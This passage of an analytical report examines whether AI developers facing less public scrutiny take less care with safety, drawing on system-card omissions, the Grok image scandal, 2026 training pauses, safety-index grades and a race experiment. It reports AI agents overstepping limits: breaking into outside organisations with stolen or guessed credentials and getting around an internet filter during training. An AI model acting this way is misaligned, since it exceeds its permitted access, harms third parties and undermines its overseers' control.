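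The effect of scrutiny also depends on what users do when they have heard nothing about a product's safety. An obscure developer has a reason to invite reporters to examine its product if users avoid anything that hasn't been vetted, but it loses little by staying obscure if they adopt anything that comes without a warning. The rush to download DeepSeek's app in January 2025 suggests that many people don't wait to hear whether a product is safe.

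Both models also include only harm to the user. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that covering wider effects on society would need a substantially different model. For the most dangerous uses, the mechanism could even have the opposite effect, because someone who wants help with a weapon prefers an unsafe product and can learn where to find one from a news report about missing safeguards.

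### Three missing system cards

In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released an important model without a system card. Anyone could see that the document was missing, so all three omissions were almost certain to be noticed. The cases therefore mostly test how much each developer minded the criticism.

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card, the report that describes a model and its testing. When TechCrunch asked about the omission, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, said Google had tested the model and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Critics pointed out that Google had promised governments, in Washington in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, to report on its significant models. Google published a six-page card on 16 April, which researchers called sparse, and a fuller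 one on 28 April.

General availability came only in June, so Google had published about two months earlier than its reply implied. The criticism is the most likely reason, though Google had also started selling wider access to a preview version in early April.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to programmers on 14 April. The next day, a spokesperson said that it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency. OpenAI kept to its decision. A month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it launched a web page with safety test results for its models, including GPT-4.1.

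xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, a day after the version of Grok on the social network X had praised Hitler. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it reckless. Both worked for competitors, but their complaint was easy to check. xAI gave no official explanation. Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, without giving the results. A card appeared on 20 August.

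| Model | Developer's reply | Days from release to a report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, so the card would come later | 22 (short card), 34 (fuller card) |
| GPT-4.1 | Not a frontier model, so no card | No card; some test results after 30 |
| Grok 4 | None from the company; an adviser said it had run tests | 42 |

xAI took nearly twice as long as Google and said less in the meantime, so by those measures the developer with the fewest users did respond less. But it eventually published a card, while OpenAI, the most closely watched developer of the three, never did. (In capability xAI wasn't trailing at all, since Grok 4 went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis's index.) OpenAI could also plausibly argue that GPT-4.1 was weaker than models it had already documented, and xAI could not say that of Grok 4.

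Pressure from critics may not explain xAI's card either. At the end of July, xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which commits developers to assessing and documenting the risks of their most powerful models. It published the card three weeks later, along with a new version of its safety framework. In all three cases, outsiders can see only a change in what the developers published. Google and Hendrycks both maintained that the tests had taken place before release, so the criticism may have made the developers more open without leading them to do more testing.

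### The Grok images

In August 2025 xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting. A reporter at The Verge found that it produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. A coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate, but xAI kept the tool on sale. The Midas Project, a member of the coalition, later said it had warned that someone would eventually use the tool to digitally undress people.

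In late December X added a button that let users alter any picture on the site with Grok, without asking the person who posted it. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result publicly, often directly below the original. Some of the people in the pictures were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

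xAI's first response to press questions was an automatic email that read "Legacy Media Lies". On 2 January French ministers reported the images to prosecutors and India's government gave X 72 hours to act. Musk, who had joked about the bikini pictures, warned the next day that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. That put the blame on users and left the tool as it was.

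Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, and on 8 January the European Commission ordered the company to keep its documents about Grok. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies. Free users could still make such images in the separate Grok app, and the British government said that turning the feature into a premium service was an insult to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

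X announced a broader change on 14 January, about three weeks after the new button appeared and on the day California's attorney general opened an investigation. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and X would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards. The Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January, and French police searched X's offices in Paris on 3 February.

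The safeguards were incomplete. Reuters reporters later asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the people pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the 55 requests in the first round. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kinds of request.

Scrutiny therefore reached xAI before most of the harm occurred, but it had no visible effect until the victims could be counted in public. Government action also seems to have had more effect than press coverage. xAI dismissed the first press reports and made both of its announced changes within a day of an official step against it. Investors and the Pentagon hardly penalised the company. On 6 January, during the scandal, it announced that it had raised $20 billion, and six days later the US defence secretary said that the Pentagon would use Grok.

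Grok was also unusually easy to expose because it posted the pictures publicly. An app that made the same pictures in private would have left outsiders no public posts to count.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Press coverage changed OpenAI's treatment of its staff much faster. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to their shares. On 22 May Piper published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise the following day.

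Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite this as a case of the media influencing the inner workings of a company. It is one of the clearer examples, since OpenAI gave way within a week and no regulator had acted. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, so dropping the threat to do so cost it no money. It was also especially worried about losing staff at the time, because its chief scientist and the head of its long-term safety team had both resigned that week.

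The whistleblowing policy took longer and had more causes. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from speaking to regulators, and Senator Charles Grassley then demanded answers from Altman. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, in a version dated October 2024. Press reports started this sequence, but by the time OpenAI published the policy, it also faced possible action by a regulator.

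Neither change involved testing a model, but both may still have affected safety, because former employees who can speak without losing a fortune are more likely to tell outsiders about a shortened test.

### The pauses of 2026

The causes of the 2026 training pauses are harder to identify. The first pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI said that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its models for release. In *Path to Astra* (2026) it added that it had delayed its largest planned such run until 28 August.

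Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Its staff had discovered the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, a real sacrifice for a company competing on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security conditions before returning to its old work.

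Anthropic announced its findings nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so publicity about a rival's scandal may well have prompted the search. But Anthropic found the breaches in its own records, and both companies had other reasons to act. Breaking into another firm's computers can lead to lawsuits or criminal charges, and a model that escapes a test could also damage its developer's own systems. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes an unresolved security problem expensive even without press coverage.

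There is stronger evidence that internal monitoring prompted OpenAI's next pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), traces it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. If the Press Trust of India's account is right, OpenAI reacted to something outsiders would probably never have noticed.

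Later that month OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. Here too the warning came from inside the company, but by then OpenAI had been in the headlines for two months and a federal investigation was under way. Its statements can't establish whether it would have shelved the model on the same internal evidence in June, before anyone was watching for escaped agents, because a company has little reason to admit that it acted out of embarrassment.

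Google's case better isolates the effect of the press. In May, its Gemini model broke into three companies by guessing passwords or finding them in a public repository. Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already reported breaches of their own, but their example had not been enough to make Google do the same. The newspaper's questions prompted Google to disclose the breaches, but not to pause.

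Axios observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development and that the companies had chosen the milder word "pacing". When a company releases models every month or two, a pause of a few weeks could mean that it is really concerned or that it is waiting for the headlines to pass.

### Anthropic's delay after its share listing

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a longer delay and said that no incident had prompted it. The announcement was an essay by its chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws on testing, outside evaluators and the speed of AI progress, and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such laws voluntarily.

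Anthropic's main measure was to delay the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was transferring more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters that make it harder to steal a model's parameters. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

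A six-week delay matters in this industry. According to Mathur, Amodei put the gap between the leading American developers at only a few months and the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

Amodei says the decision was proactive. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), supports this claim, as it had already argued for slowing down in response to AI's rapid advance since the summer. But Anthropic was also under heavy criticism from the people who had long approved of it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On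 the day of the share listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters.

The timing also fits a financial explanation. The delay became public eleven days after the listing, which had raised $81 billion. Announcing it earlier might have frightened buyers, but after the listing the proceeds were no longer at risk. However, training had been due to start in November, so managers may have made the decision only when that date arrived. The company also now had shareholders who could punish it for falling behind.

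Shareholders evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, or about $90 billion at the valuation of about $1.3 trillion that Scripps News gives. One morning's price can move for other reasons, however, and rumours had circulated that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption.

If investors did reward the delay, uneven scrutiny has an effect that the rule *S > p × R* leaves out. A famous developer can earn praise for visible caution, which offsets part of the loss from delaying. A little-known start-up would lose the same six weeks and get no headlines. The two would then have different incentives to be careful, even if they were equally likely to be exposed for cutting corners.

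Anthropic's measures could also fade. Earlier in the year, it had already weakened its written promise to pause. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei calls the new steps experiments, not permanent commitments. He proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to build the next one, while Anthropic is trying out 14 days. In Correia da Fonseca and colleagues' model, careful behaviour erodes once people stop checking, and nothing in a voluntary experiment prevents that.

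### Pressure through staff

Pressure can also reach a developer through its own employees. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that efforts to hold AI companies to account have achieved a lot for their modest size. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because the companies fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He wants more employees to object openly or resign, and more investigative journalism, expert criticism and advocacy. He also thinks such pressure can work faster than legislation.

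If he is right about staff, the reputational penalty doesn't depend only on how many customers a developer has, because a company with no product could still lose its best researchers. The chance of exposure also differs, because most employees may know about a cut that outsiders can't see. Press coverage then matters less for revealing the cut than for showing employees and potential recruits how seriously others take it.

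Amodei writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has a motive to believe this, since it justifies his strategy of staying at the frontier. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits care about.

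A draft bill that leaked in the autumn of 2026 provides a better test. Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. Under the bill, the federal government could stop the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a single court that the risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin attacked the draft and urged Anthropic's staff to object.

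thezvi's *AI #191* argues that the company's first attempts to explain itself made matters worse. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part about the states, at first conceding them little more than standards for evaluators and rules on kill switches. In his November essay, Amodei went further, writing that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go beyond it in most areas. Public criticism probably caused that shift, since the leak was the only obvious change. How much of it came from employees is unknown. The shift was also in what Anthropic asks of lawmakers, which is easier for the company to change than how it trains models.

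The argument can fail in several ways, and employers control some of them. They can penalize speaking out, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. Wiblin himself describes OpenAI dismissing three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings. OpenAI cited an unspecified breach of trust, and Wiblin cites a Wall Street Journal report that the dismissals followed from a leak investigation. If so, OpenAI may have had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, but colleagues considering speaking to a reporter will have noticed. thezvi describes quieter pressure in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, saying that current employees avoid discussing AI's dangers in public because of workplace culture and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic.

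Resignation can also weaken the pressure it is meant to apply. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over safety, and Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. Each departure attracts attention once, but it also removes someone who would have objected to the next decision, and the replacement will probably mind less. After enough resignations, a company can have no internal dissent left, even if its reputation is terrible among people who would never work there.

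Owning shares also discourages employees from dissenting, because someone whose shares are worth millions loses money if a safety scandal lowers the price. Anthropic's listing made that loss easier to calculate, but it also made it easier for employees to sell their shares and leave.

Pressure from employees and job candidates is weakest at developers that hire from a different pool. Amodei says his method works best for the leading company, and it can only influence firms whose candidates also apply to Anthropic. That clearly includes Google and OpenAI but mostly excludes DeepSeek, where a study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers had studied and worked only in China. They are unlikely to turn down a job because of something said on an American podcast, and a Chinese employee who wanted to expose a shortened safety test would have fewer independent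 newspapers to approach. This pressure also fails at a small start-up whose founders do most of the research, because the people who would have to object are the ones who decided to shorten the test.

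## Are less-watched developers less careful, and is weak scrutiny the reason?

Trailing developers look less careful than the leaders on most published measures, partly because they publish less. There is little evidence that weak scrutiny causes the rest of the gap. DeepSeek faces little pressure from its staff and gets a failing grade in the broadest public rating of AI developers' safety, but xAI also fails, and few developers have had worse press.

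### Three sets of grades

The rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Its staff used company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire to fill in 37 indicators, such as whether a developer lets outsiders test a model before release. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Not every expert graded every domain, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0 and a C 2.0, and anything under 0.7 is an F.

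Two other studies allow a check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 pieces of information, from the sources of their training data to how many people use their products. The companies fell into three groups, which averaged 78, 36 and 15. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, based only on what the documents promised.

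| Developer | Future of Life Institute: overall score, July 2026 | Its grade for risk assessment | Its grade for current harms | Stelling and colleagues: framework score | Wan and colleagues: transparency group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | 34% | middle |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | 33% | middle |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | 20% | middle |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | 21% | middle |
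| Z.ai (Beijing) | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | no framework | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | no framework | middle |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | 16% | bottom |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | no framework | middle |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | no framework | bottom |

The top three developers in the index are also the top three in capability, and had the most news coverage in early 2026. This overlap suggests that public scrutiny makes developers more careful, but doesn't prove it.

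The framework scores rank the five developers they share with the index in almost the same order as the index does. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit whose indicators and evidence the Future of Life Institute used for its own grades on frameworks. The transparency scores match the index less closely. They place DeepSeek and Alibaba in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI, with scores from 26 to 46. The three most transparent companies are IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which the institute graded.

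### When silence looks like carelessness

A developer can lose marks in the index by publishing nothing. To grade risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or break into computers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes, for example, how nine experts in biology and two in chemistry tried to get dangerous help from the model. For DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, the index lists both kinds of test as "Not Mentioned", and all three developers got an F. They may not have run such tests, or may have kept the results private. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor disclosure, and that it has to take companies' own reports as true.

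One of the 37 indicators is whether a developer answered the institute's questionnaire. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai did, and they have the five highest scores, while the four that did not reply have the four lowest. One indicator can't have produced that split by itself, but a developer that replies also supplies evidence for other indicators, such as those on whistleblower protection.

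Silence should count against a developer more when the developer would probably have published any test it ran. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all developers test for weapons risks. If an American leader would publish its tests 90% of the time, the chance that it tested, given that it has published nothing, is 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If a Chinese developer would publish its tests only 30% of the time, that chance is 41% (0.35 ÷ 0.85). Missing results should therefore worry us more about OpenAI than about DeepSeek.

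There are reasons to expect a lower publication rate in China. California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, whereas the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China on frontier risks. The Institute also suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government signals what it wants through standards and draft rules, which companies often follow before they become law.

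The gap is smaller in the grades for current harms, which depend less on disclosure because they draw on independent benchmarks and the record of incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba get a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. But these grades have their own biases. The experts considered publicly reported incidents, including the death of Adam Raine in OpenAI's case, so the grades tend to miss harm inside China, as the incident databases do. Another indicator is whether a developer stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is nearly impossible for the developer of an open-weight model. DeepSeek and Mistral also did markedly worse than the others on the safety benchmarks themselves, which is better evidence of a real difference than their missing documents.

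The most expensive tests were rare or absent. The experts found that no company had run a controlled trial to measure how much its assessed model helped people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Scrutiny has evidently not pushed even Anthropic or OpenAI that far.

### The developers without a grade

The Chinese developers ByteDance, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi, Baidu and 01.AI have no score in any of the three studies. The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly from a leaderboard of user votes in April 2026, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing heavily. Because selection depends mainly on the leaderboard, a developer can avoid a bad grade by falling far enough behind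 to be left out.

A developer can also decline to take part. Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. The researchers scored six others without their help, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, because they considered these companies too important to leave out. Baidu and 01.AI declined and got no score, but so did Microsoft and Apple, so well-known companies can avoid being scored too.

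Broken promises offer a rough view of some lesser-known developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies undertook to publish frontier safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues list 12 that did so and six that did not. The eight best-known companies among these 18 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) all published one. Of the other ten, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver did, while 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) did not. If fame were irrelevant, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding all six defaulters among the ten lesser-known companies. (IBM and Samsung also signed, but neither is on either list. If neither published a framework, the chance of so uneven a split rises to about 8%.)

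This is the best sign that developers with less attention skip safety work that outsiders can check. But wealth may also explain the difference, since most of the eight famous companies are much richer than most of the other ten. Publishing a framework is also an easy standard to meet. G42, an Emirati company, scored 24%, ahead of both Google DeepMind and Meta, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. xAI published a draft with specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity limits, and the final version left them out. Mistral may have a framework that the public can't read. It signed the EU's code of practice, under which developers of the most powerful models send their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office.

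### Coverage against grades

If attention made developers more careful, those with the most coverage should tend to have the best grades. CARMA's and Sanchis's counts of news coverage allow a crude test of this, although they measure visibility rather than criticism.

| Developer | Share of AI product coverage, 2025 | Share of AI company coverage, January to June 2026 | Safety score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
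| OpenAI | 36% (ChatGPT) | 21% | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 19% | 2% | 0.47 |
| Google | 11% (Gemini) | 16% | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | 4% (Claude) | 17% | 2.66 |
| xAI | – | 6% | 0.65 |
| Meta | – | 4% | 1.32 |

Coverage and safety scores are almost unrelated when coverage is measured by the 2025 shares, with a correlation of -0.15 on a scale from -1 to 1. Claude, whose developer had the top safety score, got a ninth of ChatGPT's coverage, while DeepSeek got the second most coverage and a failing score. With the 2026 shares and the same safety scores, the correlation is 0.90 for all six developers and 0.93 for the four that also have a 2025 figure.

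The match between the two rankings goes from nonexistent to nearly perfect when we change the year of the news coverage, so it is weak evidence. With four developers, even a perfect match would occur by chance once in 24 tries. The 2025 shares count products, while the 2026 shares count companies. The table and the counts behind it also leave out obscure developers.

Anthropic already had a C+ in the previous edition of the index, in winter 2025, when its share of coverage was 4%, so the attention it got in 2026 can't have caused that grade. It still had a C+ after its share had quadrupled.

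xAI went the other way. It dropped from fourth place in the index to seventh over a period in which Grok's sexualised images were in the news around the world. The images probably account for both the coverage and part of the low grade, since the experts cited them. But xAI also failed to return the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, which it had done for the previous edition. More scrutiny coincided with less disclosure.

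OpenAI fell in a transparency ranking despite being under heavy scrutiny throughout. Wan and colleagues have followed six companies since 2023, when Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent of the six. By 2025 they were the two least transparent. The average score for all companies fell from 58 to 40 between 2024 and 2025, but the drop is hard to interpret because the researchers replaced 55 of their 100 indicators and made some others stricter. The new indicators may also have suited the other four companies better than Meta and OpenAI.

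Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle group. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. The companies at the top, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A bank can ask how a supplier trained its model and refuse to buy without an answer, but few users of a free chatbot will do this. If that explains the top companies' scores, a few well-informed customers may do more than fame to make a developer open.

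### DeepSeek before and after it became famous

DeepSeek comes closer to a natural experiment, because it went from obscurity to worldwide fame within a week or so in January 2025. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 includes many results on mathematics, programming and general knowledge but none on dangerous capabilities. The original R1 paper was similar, with only passing references to making the model harmless. However, DeepSeek had signed a set of general safety commitments with 16 other Chinese companies in December 2024, before most of the world had heard of it.

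In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper. After comments from the journal's reviewers, DeepSeek had added a good deal about safety, including results on public benchmarks, comparisons with rival models and jailbreak tests. It judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The additions improved DeepSeek's reporting, but they came eight months after R1's release, too late to influence the decision to release it. The tests also mostly concerned harmful answers, not whether the model could help a skilled person build a weapon.

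The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted. DeepSeek released V4 in the spring of 2026, and the Future of Life Institute found no mention of tests for biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. DeepSeek's overall grade fell from a D in winter 2025 to an F. Some of that fall may be due to changes in the index, which had added an expert and two indicators, on major incidents and military use.

Fame by itself therefore seems to have changed little. But the journalists and officials who took an interest in DeepSeek seldom asked about dangerous capabilities. *Nature*'s reviewers, who could withhold approval that DeepSeek wanted, did ask about safety, and DeepSeek answered them.

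### Other reasons for a gap

Lack of money, the beliefs of a company's leaders, national rules and pressure to catch up could each make trailing developers less careful, even if the press watched everyone equally.

Money may explain some missing tests, since panels of biologists and outside evaluators are expensive, but it doesn't explain missing frameworks well, because they cost little to write. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment any rival had made on each criterion. Carrying out those commitments would cost far more than writing them, and a poor company might refuse to promise what it can't afford. But xAI had no trouble raising money and still failed, and Meta has half Anthropic's score despite being far richer.

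Leaders' beliefs explain several cases better than weak scrutiny does. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the risks of the most advanced models, and Mistral came last. At Meta, the experts noticed more interest in those risks after a change of leadership, and the company rose from sixth place to fourth. Both cases can be explained without any change in public scrutiny. Leaders' public statements are a less reliable guide to a company's care. Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and supported California's SB 1047, yet the experts found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

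National rules alone can't explain the failing grades, because xAI is American, DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French. Comparing Chinese developers is more useful, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek are subject to the same national rules. DeepSeek is by far the best known of the three abroad for its AI, but it scored about half as much as the other two. This is the reverse of what we'd expect if weak scrutiny were the main problem, though Z.ai probably raised its score by answering the questionnaire, and Alibaba is a far larger company. Law does seem to affect what developers write down. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American deadlines approached.

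Pressure to catch up is the hardest explanation to separate from weak scrutiny, because few people watch many of the developers that are behind. Meta improved its grade while trying to catch up, so the pressure doesn't always determine how careful a developer is. A developer can also be careless without being behind, as xAI was when Grok 4 was briefly the most capable model on one index.

### A race with no audience

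In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had them act as companies racing to develop a technology. No press, customers or regulator took part, so players who fell behind could not come under less scrutiny from them. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a rival who chose Safe, it paid 2.4 units while Safe paid 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it paid 2 units while Safe paid 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize.

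The danger in choosing Unsafe was a setback that wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Its probability was

*q = m × u / T*,

where *u* is the number of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, *T* is the total number of rounds and *m* is a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 60% chance of a setback. But it could happen only to a player who had won or tied.

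Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected a person's general appetite for risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10% version later, and only then examined the effects of race position and the rival's previous move, in an exploratory analysis.

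The evidence that falling behind made players reckless is weak. In the most complete of six regressions, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34% when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (p = 0.048). Leaving out the player's first choice of the game gives a smaller effect that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.113). In the two models that assume position matters equally in all situations, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

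In the fullest model, the effect of position depends on what had just happened. Adding up the coefficients for position gives the change in the log-odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead. A negative sum means that players who were behind took more risks.

| Player's previous choice | Rival's previous choice | Effect of one more step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | -0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | -0.078 |
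| Unsafe | Safe | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.205 |

Being behind was thus associated with more risk-taking only among players who had just played safe. Among those who had just taken a risk, players who were ahead were more likely to take another, so the paper's title overstates the finding.

Fernández Domingos and Han have firmer evidence that players followed their rivals. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, in all four main regressions that include the rival's last move. Even this result is not quite significant (p = 0.057) in the type of model they preregistered.

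The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks other than catching up. Only a winner or someone who tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. The game has no audience, but losers escape its penalty, much as a company that few people follow may escape damage to its reputation. Even if being behind had strongly affected players' choices, we could not have told whether they were trying to catch up or responding to the lack of risk. A better version would impose the same risk on winners and losers and vary whether spectators could see each player's choices.

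Most of the players were ordinary users of a website for paid studies, and nobody's career or company depended on the result. Fernández Domingos and Han note that real races involve reputations and regulation, and that their regressions don't establish cause. Han received funding for research on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the safety index.

### Polluting plants under new owners

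AI research lacks a comparison in which the same activity passes from an owner under pressure to one under less, but studies of pollution come closer. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) examined sales of polluting industrial plants in the United States. Companies responded to environmental pressure by selling such plants to firms that faced less of it. The buyers tended to have supply-chain links or joint ventures with the sellers, so the seller could often keep doing business with the plant.

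The main finding is that pollution did not fall after the plants were sold. This supports the idea that pressure on well-known companies can move harmful work elsewhere without reducing it. It is weaker evidence that a lack of scrutiny makes owners careless, because pollution would have to rise under the less-pressured buyers to show that. Perhaps the original owners would have cleaned up the plants if they had not been able to sell them, in which case weak scrutiny of the buyers prevented an improvement.

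The sellers' reputations did improve. They talked up their environmental policies to investors, got better ratings for social and environmental responsibility, and had lower compliance costs. Anyone who compared companies by those ratings would have concluded that pressure had made the sellers cleaner, although the same plants were still polluting under new owners. Safety grades for AI developers could mislead in the same way. If a leading developer refused to run a risky companion chatbot but sold access to its model to a little-known firm that did, the leader's grade might be unaffected, even though users would face much the same danger.

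Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, give a more direct reason to doubt that weak scrutiny makes companies less careful. They compared American companies listed on the stock market, which investors and journalists follow closely, with private ones. In data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016, independent private firms were less likely to pollute than similar listed firms, and less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private firms with financial backers such as private equity funds did not differ from listed ones.

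The type of attention seems to matter here too. Listed companies get more attention, but much of it concerns profits, and pressure to meet profit targets may outweigh any fear of being seen as polluters. Among the listed companies, those with more mutual fund ownership and larger boards emitted less, which suggests that oversight by people with power over managers can help.

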